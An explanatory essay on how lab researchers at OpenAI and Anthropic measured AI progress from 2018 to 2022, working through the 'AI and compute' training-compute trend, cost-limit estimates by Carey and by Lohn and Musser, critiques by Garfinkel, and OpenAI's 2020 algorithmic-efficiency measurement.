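# Measuring AI progress as a policy project of lab researchers, 2018–2022

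## What was measured, and who measured it

Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of researchers, working first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, published measurements of how fast AI was advancing. They counted the computation that went into well-known AI systems, estimated how quickly better methods cut the computation needed for the same result, and fitted formulas that predict how much a system improves as its developers scale it up. Both organisations also build AI systems. OpenAI began as a non-profit research company in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The researchers wrote for their colleagues and for governments, which they hoped would start measuring AI too.

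Nearly all the systems they measured were neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through a long chain of additions and multiplications. A large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determines the output. To train the network, a computer runs it on an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The trained network is called a model, and running it for users is called inference.

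### Three inputs, and why compute was the one to count

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018): new algorithms, data, and the amount of compute (computation) available for training. Data here means either labelled examples or an environment that a system can practise in, such as a game. Amodei and Hernandez considered algorithms and data hard to track and compute "unusually quantifiable". Ideas for algorithms have no natural unit, and the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its quality, but compute can be measured by counting arithmetic operations, each of which counts the same. Published papers also tended to include enough detail to estimate the total, such as the number of chips and the days of training.

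Amodei and Hernandez chose to measure the compute used to train one model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By the usual convention, it covers only the final training run and omits earlier failed and exploratory runs. It also omits inference, which took up most of the world's neural-network compute in 2018. A training-compute figure is therefore well below the total compute a developer uses on a model over its whole life.

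Compute is also only an input. OpenAI's researchers conceded in the same post that applying massive compute to a problem sometimes just exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. Two years later, in the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez compared measuring AI progress with accounting. He said an accountant has revenue and costs, which connect directly to what the company cares about, while AI progress had nothing like that and was among the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure.

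### The units

A FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Floating point is the usual way computers store fractions. OpenAI counted each addition or multiplication as one FLOP, whatever the numerical precision, and admitted that this makes the name slightly wrong.

Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is a rate, while training compute is an amount. OpenAI's unit, the petaflop/s-day, multiplies a rate by a time to give an amount, as a kilowatt-hour does for electricity. It equals the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the exact figure is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which OpenAI rounded to 10^20.

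AlexNet makes a good small example. This image-recognition network of 2012 convinced much of the field that neural networks worked, and one of its three creators, Ilya Sutskever, went on to co-found OpenAI. Its creators trained it on two graphics cards for between five and six days. Each card had a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, and OpenAI assumed that training used about a third of that:

$$2 \times 0.00158 \times 5.5 \times 0.33 \approx 0.006 \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

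Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, was at the other end of OpenAI's graph and took about 300,000 times as much. A machine running steadily at one petaflop/s would have finished training AlexNet in eight or nine minutes and AlphaGo Zero in close to five years.

Factors like 300,000 are hard to compare with one another, so researchers convert them into a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If something grows by a factor *G* over a period *t*, it has doubled log₂ *G* times, and

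$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{t}{\log_2 G}$$

A 300,000-fold increase is a little over 18 doublings, since 18 doublings multiply a quantity by 262,144. Over about 62 months, that is one doubling every 3.4 months, the figure OpenAI reported from a line fitted through all its data points. At that rate, the quantity grows roughly tenfold a year.

Researchers measure the results of training with benchmarks, which are fixed test sets with scoring rules. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) gave the US Congress the best-known example, in which accuracy on a standard image-recognition test rose from about 85% in 2012 to about 98% five years later. That change can look modest as a 13-point rise in accuracy, or dramatic as a more than sevenfold drop in the error rate, from 15% to 2%. With scores this high, the test has little room to show further progress. Low scores also need careful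 interpretation. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) discusses MMLU, a language-understanding benchmark on which blind guessing earns 25%, so a score of 28% means very little.

Loss is a model's average prediction error, and lower is better. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Researchers average this over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so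 long as the model has enough data. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.85, and the typical probability the model gives the right token would rise from 5.0% to 5.8%. Users would not notice the gain from one doubling, but the gains from repeated doublings add up.

### The people and their teams

OpenAI announced in an August 2016 staff update that Amodei and Jack Clark had joined. Amodei came from Google Brain, Google's neural-network research group. He had been a lead author of Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, and a main author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning. He later helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and became vice-president of research.

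Clark was a journalist who had covered AI and distributed computing for Bloomberg. OpenAI hired him as Strategy and Communications Director, a post that included policy from the start, and he later became Policy Director. He also wrote *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research with more than ten thousand readers, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), and helped run the AI Index, a Stanford University project that compiles data on the field. On 18 April 2018, four weeks before the compute analysis came out, he told a House subcommittee that the government should itself be measuring AI.

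Hernandez had been a data scientist at Twitch, a video game streaming site, where he built an exercise in which colleagues guessed company statistics, attached probabilities to their guesses and immediately saw how well they had done. He then advised Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on forecasting before joining OpenAI, where the compute analysis was his first project. There had never been a job description for his work. He chose to do it inside a lab because good experts' time is a forecaster's scarcest resource, and an AI lab employs many such experts.

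By 2020 Hernandez belonged to OpenAI's Foresight team, which the company counted among its safety teams. Its members were mostly former physicists who studied the science underlying machine learning and its large-scale trends. Clark ran the Policy team. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that Foresight produced examples of useful measurement and answered the Policy team's technical questions, while people such as Clark and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman could take the results to Congress. He hoped that officials would take over some of the tracking, and he expected the lab to keep doing the research that needed more expertise and hand it over to them.

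Girish Sastry and Miles Brundage were also on the policy staff. Sastry, a co-author of the compute analysis, worked on forecasting and on compute governance, the study of how governments might use control over computing hardware to oversee AI. Brundage came to OpenAI in 2018 after a doctorate in science and technology studies, a post at Oxford and a period at the US Department of Energy, and he became head of policy research. Both later contributed to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). One of its arguments for regulating AI through compute is that compute is quantifiable, the quality that had attracted Amodei and Hernandez to it in 2018.

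The group split at the end of 2020. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". They founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive and Clark as a co-founder. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of funding in May 2021, it listed "AI & Compute" and "Scaling Laws" among the team's earlier research. Hernandez also moved to Anthropic, as did Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, who had all worked on the scaling laws. By 2022 most of the people who had measured AI progress at OpenAI between 2018 and 2020 were at Anthropic, though Brundage and Sastry stayed at OpenAI.

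All of them were measuring an industry that paid their salaries. Brundage gave this as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had surely been biased to some degree, and that people are right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. I would not apply this worry about bias equally to everything the group published.

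The compute figures were published with their arithmetic, so any reader with the original papers could redo the calculations. But few people outside a large lab could afford to repeat the scaling experiments.

### What existed before 2018

The model for these measurements was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In OpenAI's 2020 efficiency analysis, Hernandez and Brown noted that a chip had 64 transistors when Gordon Moore described the trend in 1965, and that the iPhone 11's processor has 8.5 billion. That is 27 doublings in 54 years, or one every two years.

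Hernandez was interested in how people had used the trend. He argued that someone in the 1960s who trusted it could foresee the internet and the smartphone, and could justify investments in basic science that would take 30 or 40 years to pay off. A computer then filled a room, but a planner could extend the curve to estimate when one would fit on a desk, and later in a pocket. Chip designers also had to take the trend into account. A specialised chip two to four times better than a general-purpose one was seldom worth its cost, because ordinary chips would catch up within two to four years. Arden Koehler, who was interviewing him, couldn't quite see how cheaper computation would let anyone predict the internet. Her doubt was reasonable, because the curve gave the future price of computation but people still had to guess what others would do with it, and Hernandez was arguing with the benefit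 of hindsight.

Moore's law is also used inconsistently. Some writers mean transistors per chip and others mean computation per dollar, which by Hernandez's account has improved more slowly since some time in the 2000s. OpenAI changed the doubling time in its own comparison. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the first wording of OpenAI's compute analysis, which compared AI's growth with an 18-month doubling that would have yielded a 12-fold increase. The later version uses a two-year doubling, which would have yielded a 7-fold increase.

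AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, put its page up one day after OpenAI's post and noted that it had not checked the calculations. One of its founders, Katja Grace, had already compiled a study of algorithmic progress in six areas of computing, and OpenAI thanked her for help with the 2018 analysis.

The most ambitious earlier attempt came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, in June 2017. EFF said at the launch that it wanted to know which kinds of AI it should prepare to deal with on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts", and no single place collected the state of the art. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) built a public notebook that sorted the field into problems, such as image classification or translation. Under each problem they listed metrics, usually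 tied to a test dataset, and under each metric the dated scores of particular systems. They also tagged problems by difficulty relative to people, from things most humans can do to things no human organisation can. Some problems had no metric, and they left space there for someone to propose one.

Many of the people and organizations that later worked on measuring AI progress were already involved. The notebook incorporated Grace's data and a collection of progress measurements by Clark and Brundage, its makers thanked Amodei for advice, and Open Philanthropy paid for the work. EFF also supplied data to the first AI Index later that year. But the notebook needed someone to keep entering results by hand or repairing the programs that gathered them, and the project became largely inactive after 2017. More staff would not have solved its other problem, which was that translation scores and Atari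 scores have no common unit, so its dozens of graphs could not be combined into one rate of progress. OpenAI's compute graph the following year put vision, translation and game-playing systems on a single axis, but it measured the compute used to train them rather than their abilities.

The main publications, in order:

- 2017 onwards: the AI Index reports from Stanford, which Clark helped to produce.
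- May 2018: *AI and compute*, on the growth of training compute since 2012.
- January 2020: *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, on how loss falls with model size, data and compute.
- May 2020: *AI and Efficiency*, on how much less compute a fixed result needs as algorithms improve.
- August 2021: *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a proposal by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark.
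- June 2022: *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, on abilities that appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly.

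## OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute

Amodei and Hernandez published *AI and compute* on OpenAI's blog on 16 May 2018. The post centers on a graph of training compute against date for 15 AI systems. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies compute by the same factor, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points rise from AlexNet and other systems in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017.

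### Which systems counted

OpenAI plotted 15 results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. It did not list the systems it had considered or define "well known", so someone else applying the same criteria could have chosen a different 15. Because of the compute criterion, the graph tracks the projects that used the most compute and leaves out what a typical researcher used.

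The systems came from several fields. AlexNet, VGG and ResNets recognise images, Deep Speech 2 transcribes speech, and Seq2Seq and Google's Neural Machine Translation translate text. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero play board games, and an OpenAI program plays the video game Dota 2.

### Two ways of estimating compute

Where a paper described its network fully enough, OpenAI counted operations. A network's forward pass is the calculation that turns one example into an output. Most of it consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. One training example therefore costs three forward passes. Training repeats this for every example in the dataset, and goes through the whole dataset several times. Each complete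 pass through the data is an epoch:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{multiply-adds per forward pass} \times 2 \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and its creators trained it on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs:

$$(0.75 \times 10^9) \times 2 \times 3 \times (1.2 \times 10^6) \times 90 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI printed 0.0054, presumably because it rounded the inputs for publication.

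Other papers gave too little detail to count the operations but reported the hardware and training time. For these, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the days of training and an assumed utilization, which is the share of the rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. Based on its own experience, it usually assumed 33% for GPUs (graphics processing units) and 17% for ordinary processors. OpenAI used this method to estimate 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet.

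The two estimates of AlexNet's training compute differ by about 7%. The GPU-time estimate is about 0.0063 petaflop/s-days if training took six days and about 0.0052 if it took five, so it is too imprecise to expect closer agreement.

OpenAI printed both estimates for five systems, here in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 |
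| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is about 40%, well inside the factor of 2 to 3 within which OpenAI aimed to be correct. The Deep Speech 2 figure is closer to the operation count because OpenAI assumed a utilization of 50% for it. The usual 33% would have given 0.16, about half the operation count. OpenAI departed from its standard assumption wherever it knew more about a project, and Amodei had been a lead author of Deep Speech 2. OpenAI also checked most of its estimates with the papers' authors.

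Errors of this size hardly affect the trend. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, a threefold overestimate would give a system the amount of compute expected five or six months later, and the graph covers more than five years.

Two of the larger figures are uncertain for reasons beyond ordinary measurement error. One is the figure for Google's translation system. Google's paper described a research model, but the production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the research model's compute by about 32, the geometric mean of that range, which raised the estimate from roughly 2.5 to 79 petaflop/s-days.

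The analysis's stated aim was to measure the compute used to train a single model, but its figure of 22 petaflop/s-days for Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which a program tries out network designs, covers the training of 12,800 networks. That is about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days per network, a third of what AlexNet took.

### The 300,000-fold rise

OpenAI did not publish a calculation for AlphaGo Zero, the highest point on its graph. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) used 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is about 320,000 times the 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, which is consistent with OpenAI's "more than 300,000x".

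The first version of the post and most of the early commentary give the doubling time as 3.5 months, which was a rounding error. The original caption, which AI Impacts preserves, gives 3.43 months for the line of best fit, and OpenAI later changed the headline figure to 3.4. Over five years, the difference between 3.5 and 3.4 changes total growth by a factor of about 1.4, which is less than the uncertainty in a single data point.

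OpenAI divided the history of training compute into four eras. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning, so the results on the graph would have been hard to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used one to eight GPUs and 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. They split the training examples among the GPUs and combined the adjustments each one computed. Beyond a certain number of GPUs, adding more helped less and less.

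In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around that limit. They trained on much larger batches of examples, searched over many network designs in parallel, or had a program play against itself on many machines and learn from the games, as AlphaGo Zero did. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which were built for neural networks, also helped, as did faster connections between chips. OpenAI attributed the growth in compute partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

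### Extending the graph back to 1959

In November 2019, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an addendum on older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that they dated to 1959. They found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, close to Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. They thought early growth was probably slower because of limits on available compute and on people's willingness to pay for larger experiments.

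The addendum's most interesting claim is that AI winters, the periods when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, had little effect on the compute used to train models. The evidence is too thin to support this. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts ten papers behind the addendum, or about one for every five years. Old papers often left out details of their hardware, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. At a two-year doubling time, a tenfold error equals nearly seven years of growth. A pause of several years could easily go unnoticed in such data. OpenAI also left out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment in one of the booms but are not trained in the way these models are.

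The two-year doubling has held up better. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 21 months from 19 systems published between 1952 and 2010, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months.

### What OpenAI claimed about the future

OpenAI believed it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and gave several reasons to expect more growth. Startups were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine the new methods of using many chips, multiplying the gains. The largest training runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Companies already owned or could afford far larger fleets for inference, and could use some of them for training. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough.

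The post also said that cost would eventually stop researchers from adding chips, and physics would stop the chips from improving. It noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". But at the post's growth rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, going from $5 million to $1 trillion, a 200,000-fold increase, would take only about five years, or somewhat longer if chips got cheaper.

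Amodei and Hernandez added that past trends were not enough to predict how long this one would last or what would happen while it did. They argued that even a reasonable chance of rapidly growing capabilities made work on safety and malicious use urgent, and that policymakers should act before the trend had run its course. Like the case for buying insurance, this argument depends on how bad the outcome could be as well as how likely it is, and the graph is evidence only about the likelihood.

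In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI more specifically asked policymakers to consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for universities. OpenAI had already asked Congress for this. In a reply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, it had also proposed dedicated computing clusters where universities and companies could test the safety of AI systems together.

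OpenAI was less cautious when it presented the trend to politicians. Its post had said that it was hard to be sure the trend would stop, but according to Carey, Brockman told a House committee hearing in 2018 that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years using only proven hardware.

### How soon the money would run out

Carey, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to Brockman's prediction with a calculation published on 10 July 2018. It requires the cost of the largest experiment in 2018, how fast that cost was rising, and the most anyone would pay.

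Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. DeepMind developed it on hardware worth up to $35 million, which other projects also used. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of that.

Compute per experiment grew tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. At those rates, falling prices would account for a 3- to 18-fold increase in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Spending had to grow at least 17,000-fold to account for the rest of the 300,000-fold increase. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

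For the most that a company might spend, Carey took $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he took $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly what the Manhattan Project had cost at its peak. Then

$$\text{years left} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{maximum spending}}{\text{current cost}}\right) \times \text{years per tenfold rise in cost}$$

A company's spending could grow 2,000-fold, from $10 million to $20 billion, in about 3.7 to 4.6 years. The government could sustain that growth for 5 to 6 years. New hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 or 4 years, so Carey's outer limit was about a decade. These were all upper bounds, since spending could level off much sooner if the research did not prove worth the money.

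Carey makes a small arithmetic mistake, using the number of years per tenfold increase in compute (0.97) where the formula needs the number of tenfold increases per year (1.03). With the right number, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, so the limits come sooner, at about 3.5 to 4.2 years for a company and 4.5 to 5.5 for the government. This slightly strengthens Carey's case that Brockman's five years was a bold prediction.

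Carey thought the trend could be important even if it ended early. Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain have a median of 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, simulating a brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. The trend would pass that mark within three and a half years, just before companies ran out of money. But the estimates range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second, so the largest experiments might already have passed the mark or might not reach it for decades.

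In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the cost exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (Lohn and Musser 2022). They started with the price of renting Google's chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran constantly at full speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train and would have cost $1.65 million at that price, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic. On OpenAI's trend, a model at the end of 2021 would take just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

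A model that kept to the trendline would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay the GDP date only slightly, to November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

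They also estimated, from Nvidia's sales and market share, that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. At that rate, by December 2025 a single model on the trendline would need every such chip in the world for three years. The estimate was rough and probably much too high, because they assumed that the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue equalled the data-centre share of its chips, and data-centre chips cost more. But with compute on the trendline growing tenfold a year, even a tenfold error would move the date by only about a year, so crude cost and supply estimates were good enough to show that the trend had to end.

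The remaining constraint was coordination between chips. Large models no longer fit on one chip, and a single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model from Nvidia and Microsoft, occupied 280 GPUs. The chips have to pass intermediate results to one another, which can delay the whole calculation.

Energy played little part in Lohn and Musser's case. In an endnote, they put the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. They warned against overstating these emissions, since Bitcoin had produced about 100,000 times as much in 2018, but expected them to become enormous if the compute trend continued.

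Lohn and Musser expected growth in training compute to slow rather than stop, with more of the progress coming from better algorithms and better use of hardware. They therefore advised the US government to train and attract researchers rather than try to outspend its rivals on compute. Growth continued at a slower rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated on a page updated in November 2026 that training compute for the leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020.

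### Whether faster growth is good news for AI progress

Neither OpenAI's graph nor these cost calculations measured what the extra compute had achieved. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), a news report published the day after OpenAI's analysis, quotes Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at the teaching and research group fast.ai, who called OpenAI's reading "totally backwards". Howard thought that researchers used whatever hardware they could get, and that the graph therefore showed only that they could get more of it.

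Ben Garfinkel, Carey's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, went further in December 2018. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, he pointed out that the data could just as easily suggest that very capable AI would arrive later than people had thought. Many had taken the graph as a sign that it would arrive sooner, and Brockman had used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything people can, might be near. But everyone had already seen the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, so anyone who now learned that it had taken far more compute than they had assumed should conclude that each increase in compute produced less progress than they had thought. They should also expect the increases to end sooner, for Carey's reasons.

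By OpenAI's figures, an observer who assumed that training compute was growing at the pace of Moore's law would have expected a 7-fold increase, or not quite three doublings. The actual increase was about 18 doublings, so each doubling produced about a sixth of the progress that the observer would have attributed to it.

Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading should be the default, because it is how people usually read such data in other fields. When drug companies spend more and more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, people don't usually take the rising budgets as a sign that a breakthrough is close. AI might be different, but someone would have to explain why.

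*On AI and Compute*, a reply posted in March 2019, puts the disagreement into an equation:

$$\text{capability} = \text{compute} \times \text{algorithms}$$

If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either capability is also higher than people thought or the algorithms are worse. If people can judge the capability of current systems accurately, only the estimate of the algorithms can change, so Garfinkel's conclusion follows. According to the reply, this is probably the right default, but there is some room to raise the estimate of capability, since nobody can measure it precisely. The reply also relies on Carey's brain comparison. If AI systems were about to have as much compute as a human brain, disappointing returns so far would matter less.

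I find Garfinkel's argument convincing as an objection to the inference that many readers drew. It does not show that progress would be slow. That depends on how much further compute could grow and how much the extra compute would improve AI systems, and in 2018 nobody had published a good measurement of that improvement. The argument also doesn't refute OpenAI's policy conclusion, which required only a reasonable chance of rapid progress.

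### How much depends on AlphaGo Zero

The 300,000-fold increase comes from AlphaGo Zero, and with only 15 points on the graph, a few unusual systems could also have produced the 3.4-month doubling time. OpenAI's appendix contains calculations for 11 of the 15 systems, all published by the end of 2016, before AlphaGo Zero. A line fitted to those 11, using the date each paper first appeared, gives a doubling time of about 3.7 months, so the rapid growth did not depend on the Go programs.

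Other data points affect the trend more. DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, used only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total. A journalist quoted by Synced noticed how far it lay from the rest, and it does not seem to have met the condition of using a lot of compute for its time. Such a low point near the start makes the trend line steeper. Without DQN, the doubling time for the remaining ten systems is 4.1 months. Removing OpenAI's multiplier of 32 from the translation system's compute as well raises it to 4.7 months. That is still about five times as fast as Moore's law, but it means growth of roughly sixfold a year instead of more than tenfold.

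Sevilla and colleagues got a similar result with more data. They found 31 systems from OpenAI's period and calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. When they removed seven exceptionally large systems, mostly from the end of the period, the doubling time lengthened to 4.5 months. Their figure for the decade to 2022 was 5.7 months.

AlphaGo Zero has a much larger effect on how fast training compute appears to have grown afterward. Lohn and Musser's trendline reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which used about a fifth or a sixth of that. The same trendline gives about 36 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero was some 50 times above it. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero itself, as Carey did, would have predicted about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020, nearly 300 times what GPT-3 used. Growth over this period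 therefore looks like a mild slowdown when measured from the trendline, but a near standstill when measured from AlphaGo Zero, the highest point.

Lohn and Musser were inconsistent about whether the trend had held. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3, but also that GPT-3 was below the curve. Their figure of a 600,000-fold increase between the two models implies one doubling every 4.8 months.

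OpenAI's decision to count only headline results is a separate problem that more data on large systems cannot fix. Garfinkel noted that the graph is informative if progress depends on what the best-funded team can do, but not very informative if progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher. OpenAI listed six important results that had used modest amounts of compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than VGG's three years earlier and about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's.

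## OpenAI's 2020 measurement of algorithmic efficiency

In May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published a measurement of algorithmic efficiency in a blog post, *AI and Efficiency*, and a longer paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Results like the transformer, which took little compute, don't stand out in a graph of the largest training runs, and they wanted a measurement that would count them. They picked a level of performance that an old system had reached and measured how much compute later methods needed to reach it. They found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months.

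### Holding performance fixed

The idea comes from computer science, where researchers judge an algorithm by how much computation it needs to get the right answer. A simple method of sorting a list of *n* items takes about *n*² steps, and a better one takes about *n* log *n*. For a million items, the better method needs roughly 50,000 times fewer steps.

Nobody can write down such a formula for a neural network. Its answers are approximate, and the difficulty of recognising a photograph has no natural measure like the length of a list. Machine learning researchers therefore usually report a new best score and leave out the compute used to reach it. A reader can't tell from the score whether the method was better or the network was just bigger. Scores on different tasks are also hard to compare. If the score is fixed, only the compute varies, and compute has the same unit for every task.

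OpenAI's researchers fixed the score at AlexNet's level on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training images in a thousand categories. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. AlexNet scored 79.1% when they trained it. Its creators had reported 83.0%, but may have scored it differently.

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks. They trained most of these from existing open-source code, on the same images, and recorded how many epochs each one took to match AlexNet. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the epochs by the number of images and the operations per image. They then kept only the networks that needed less compute than every earlier one. Because the images were the same throughout, better data could not explain the gains.

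Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than dollars because a price reflects several kinds of progress. Entrants in a contest called DAWNBench cut the cost of training a network to the level of ResNet-50, a stronger image network from 2015, from $2,323 to $12.60. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of those chips all contributed to this 184-fold drop. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in the number of operations needed to reach the same level.

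### The arithmetic behind the 44-fold gain

Six networks held the record at some point. Compute here is in teraflop/s-days, each a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day:

| Network | Published | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billions of operations per image | Compute | Gain since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
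| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

The operations per image cover one forward pass, and training costs three times as much. For the first and last networks, the totals are:

$$\text{AlexNet: } (0.77 \times 10^9) \times 3 \times (1.28 \times 10^6) \times 90 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{17}$$

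$$\text{EfficientNet-b0: } (0.39 \times 10^9) \times 3 \times (1.28 \times 10^6) \times 4 \approx 6.0 \times 10^{15}$$

Training AlexNet took 44 times as many operations as training EfficientNet to the same accuracy. The 2020 total for AlexNet is about half of OpenAI's 2018 figure, apparently because the software used in 2020 counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. This doesn't affect the ratio as long as every network is counted the same way.

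A 44-fold gain over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 15.4 months. A line fitted through all six points gives a doubling time of 15.8 months, which rounds to the published 16. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would have given 3.5 doublings over the same period, or an 11-fold gain.

The gains came from making fewer passes through the training data and doing less work on each image. GoogLeNet did more work per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes, while the ShuffleNets saved mostly on the work per image. Hernandez and Brown credited sparser connections, which skip many of the multiplications; shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it to later layers; and batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training. They also credited choosing a sensible size for the network and having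 a program search for good designs. They did not measure each contribution separately, and relied partly on what the inventors had said about their own work.

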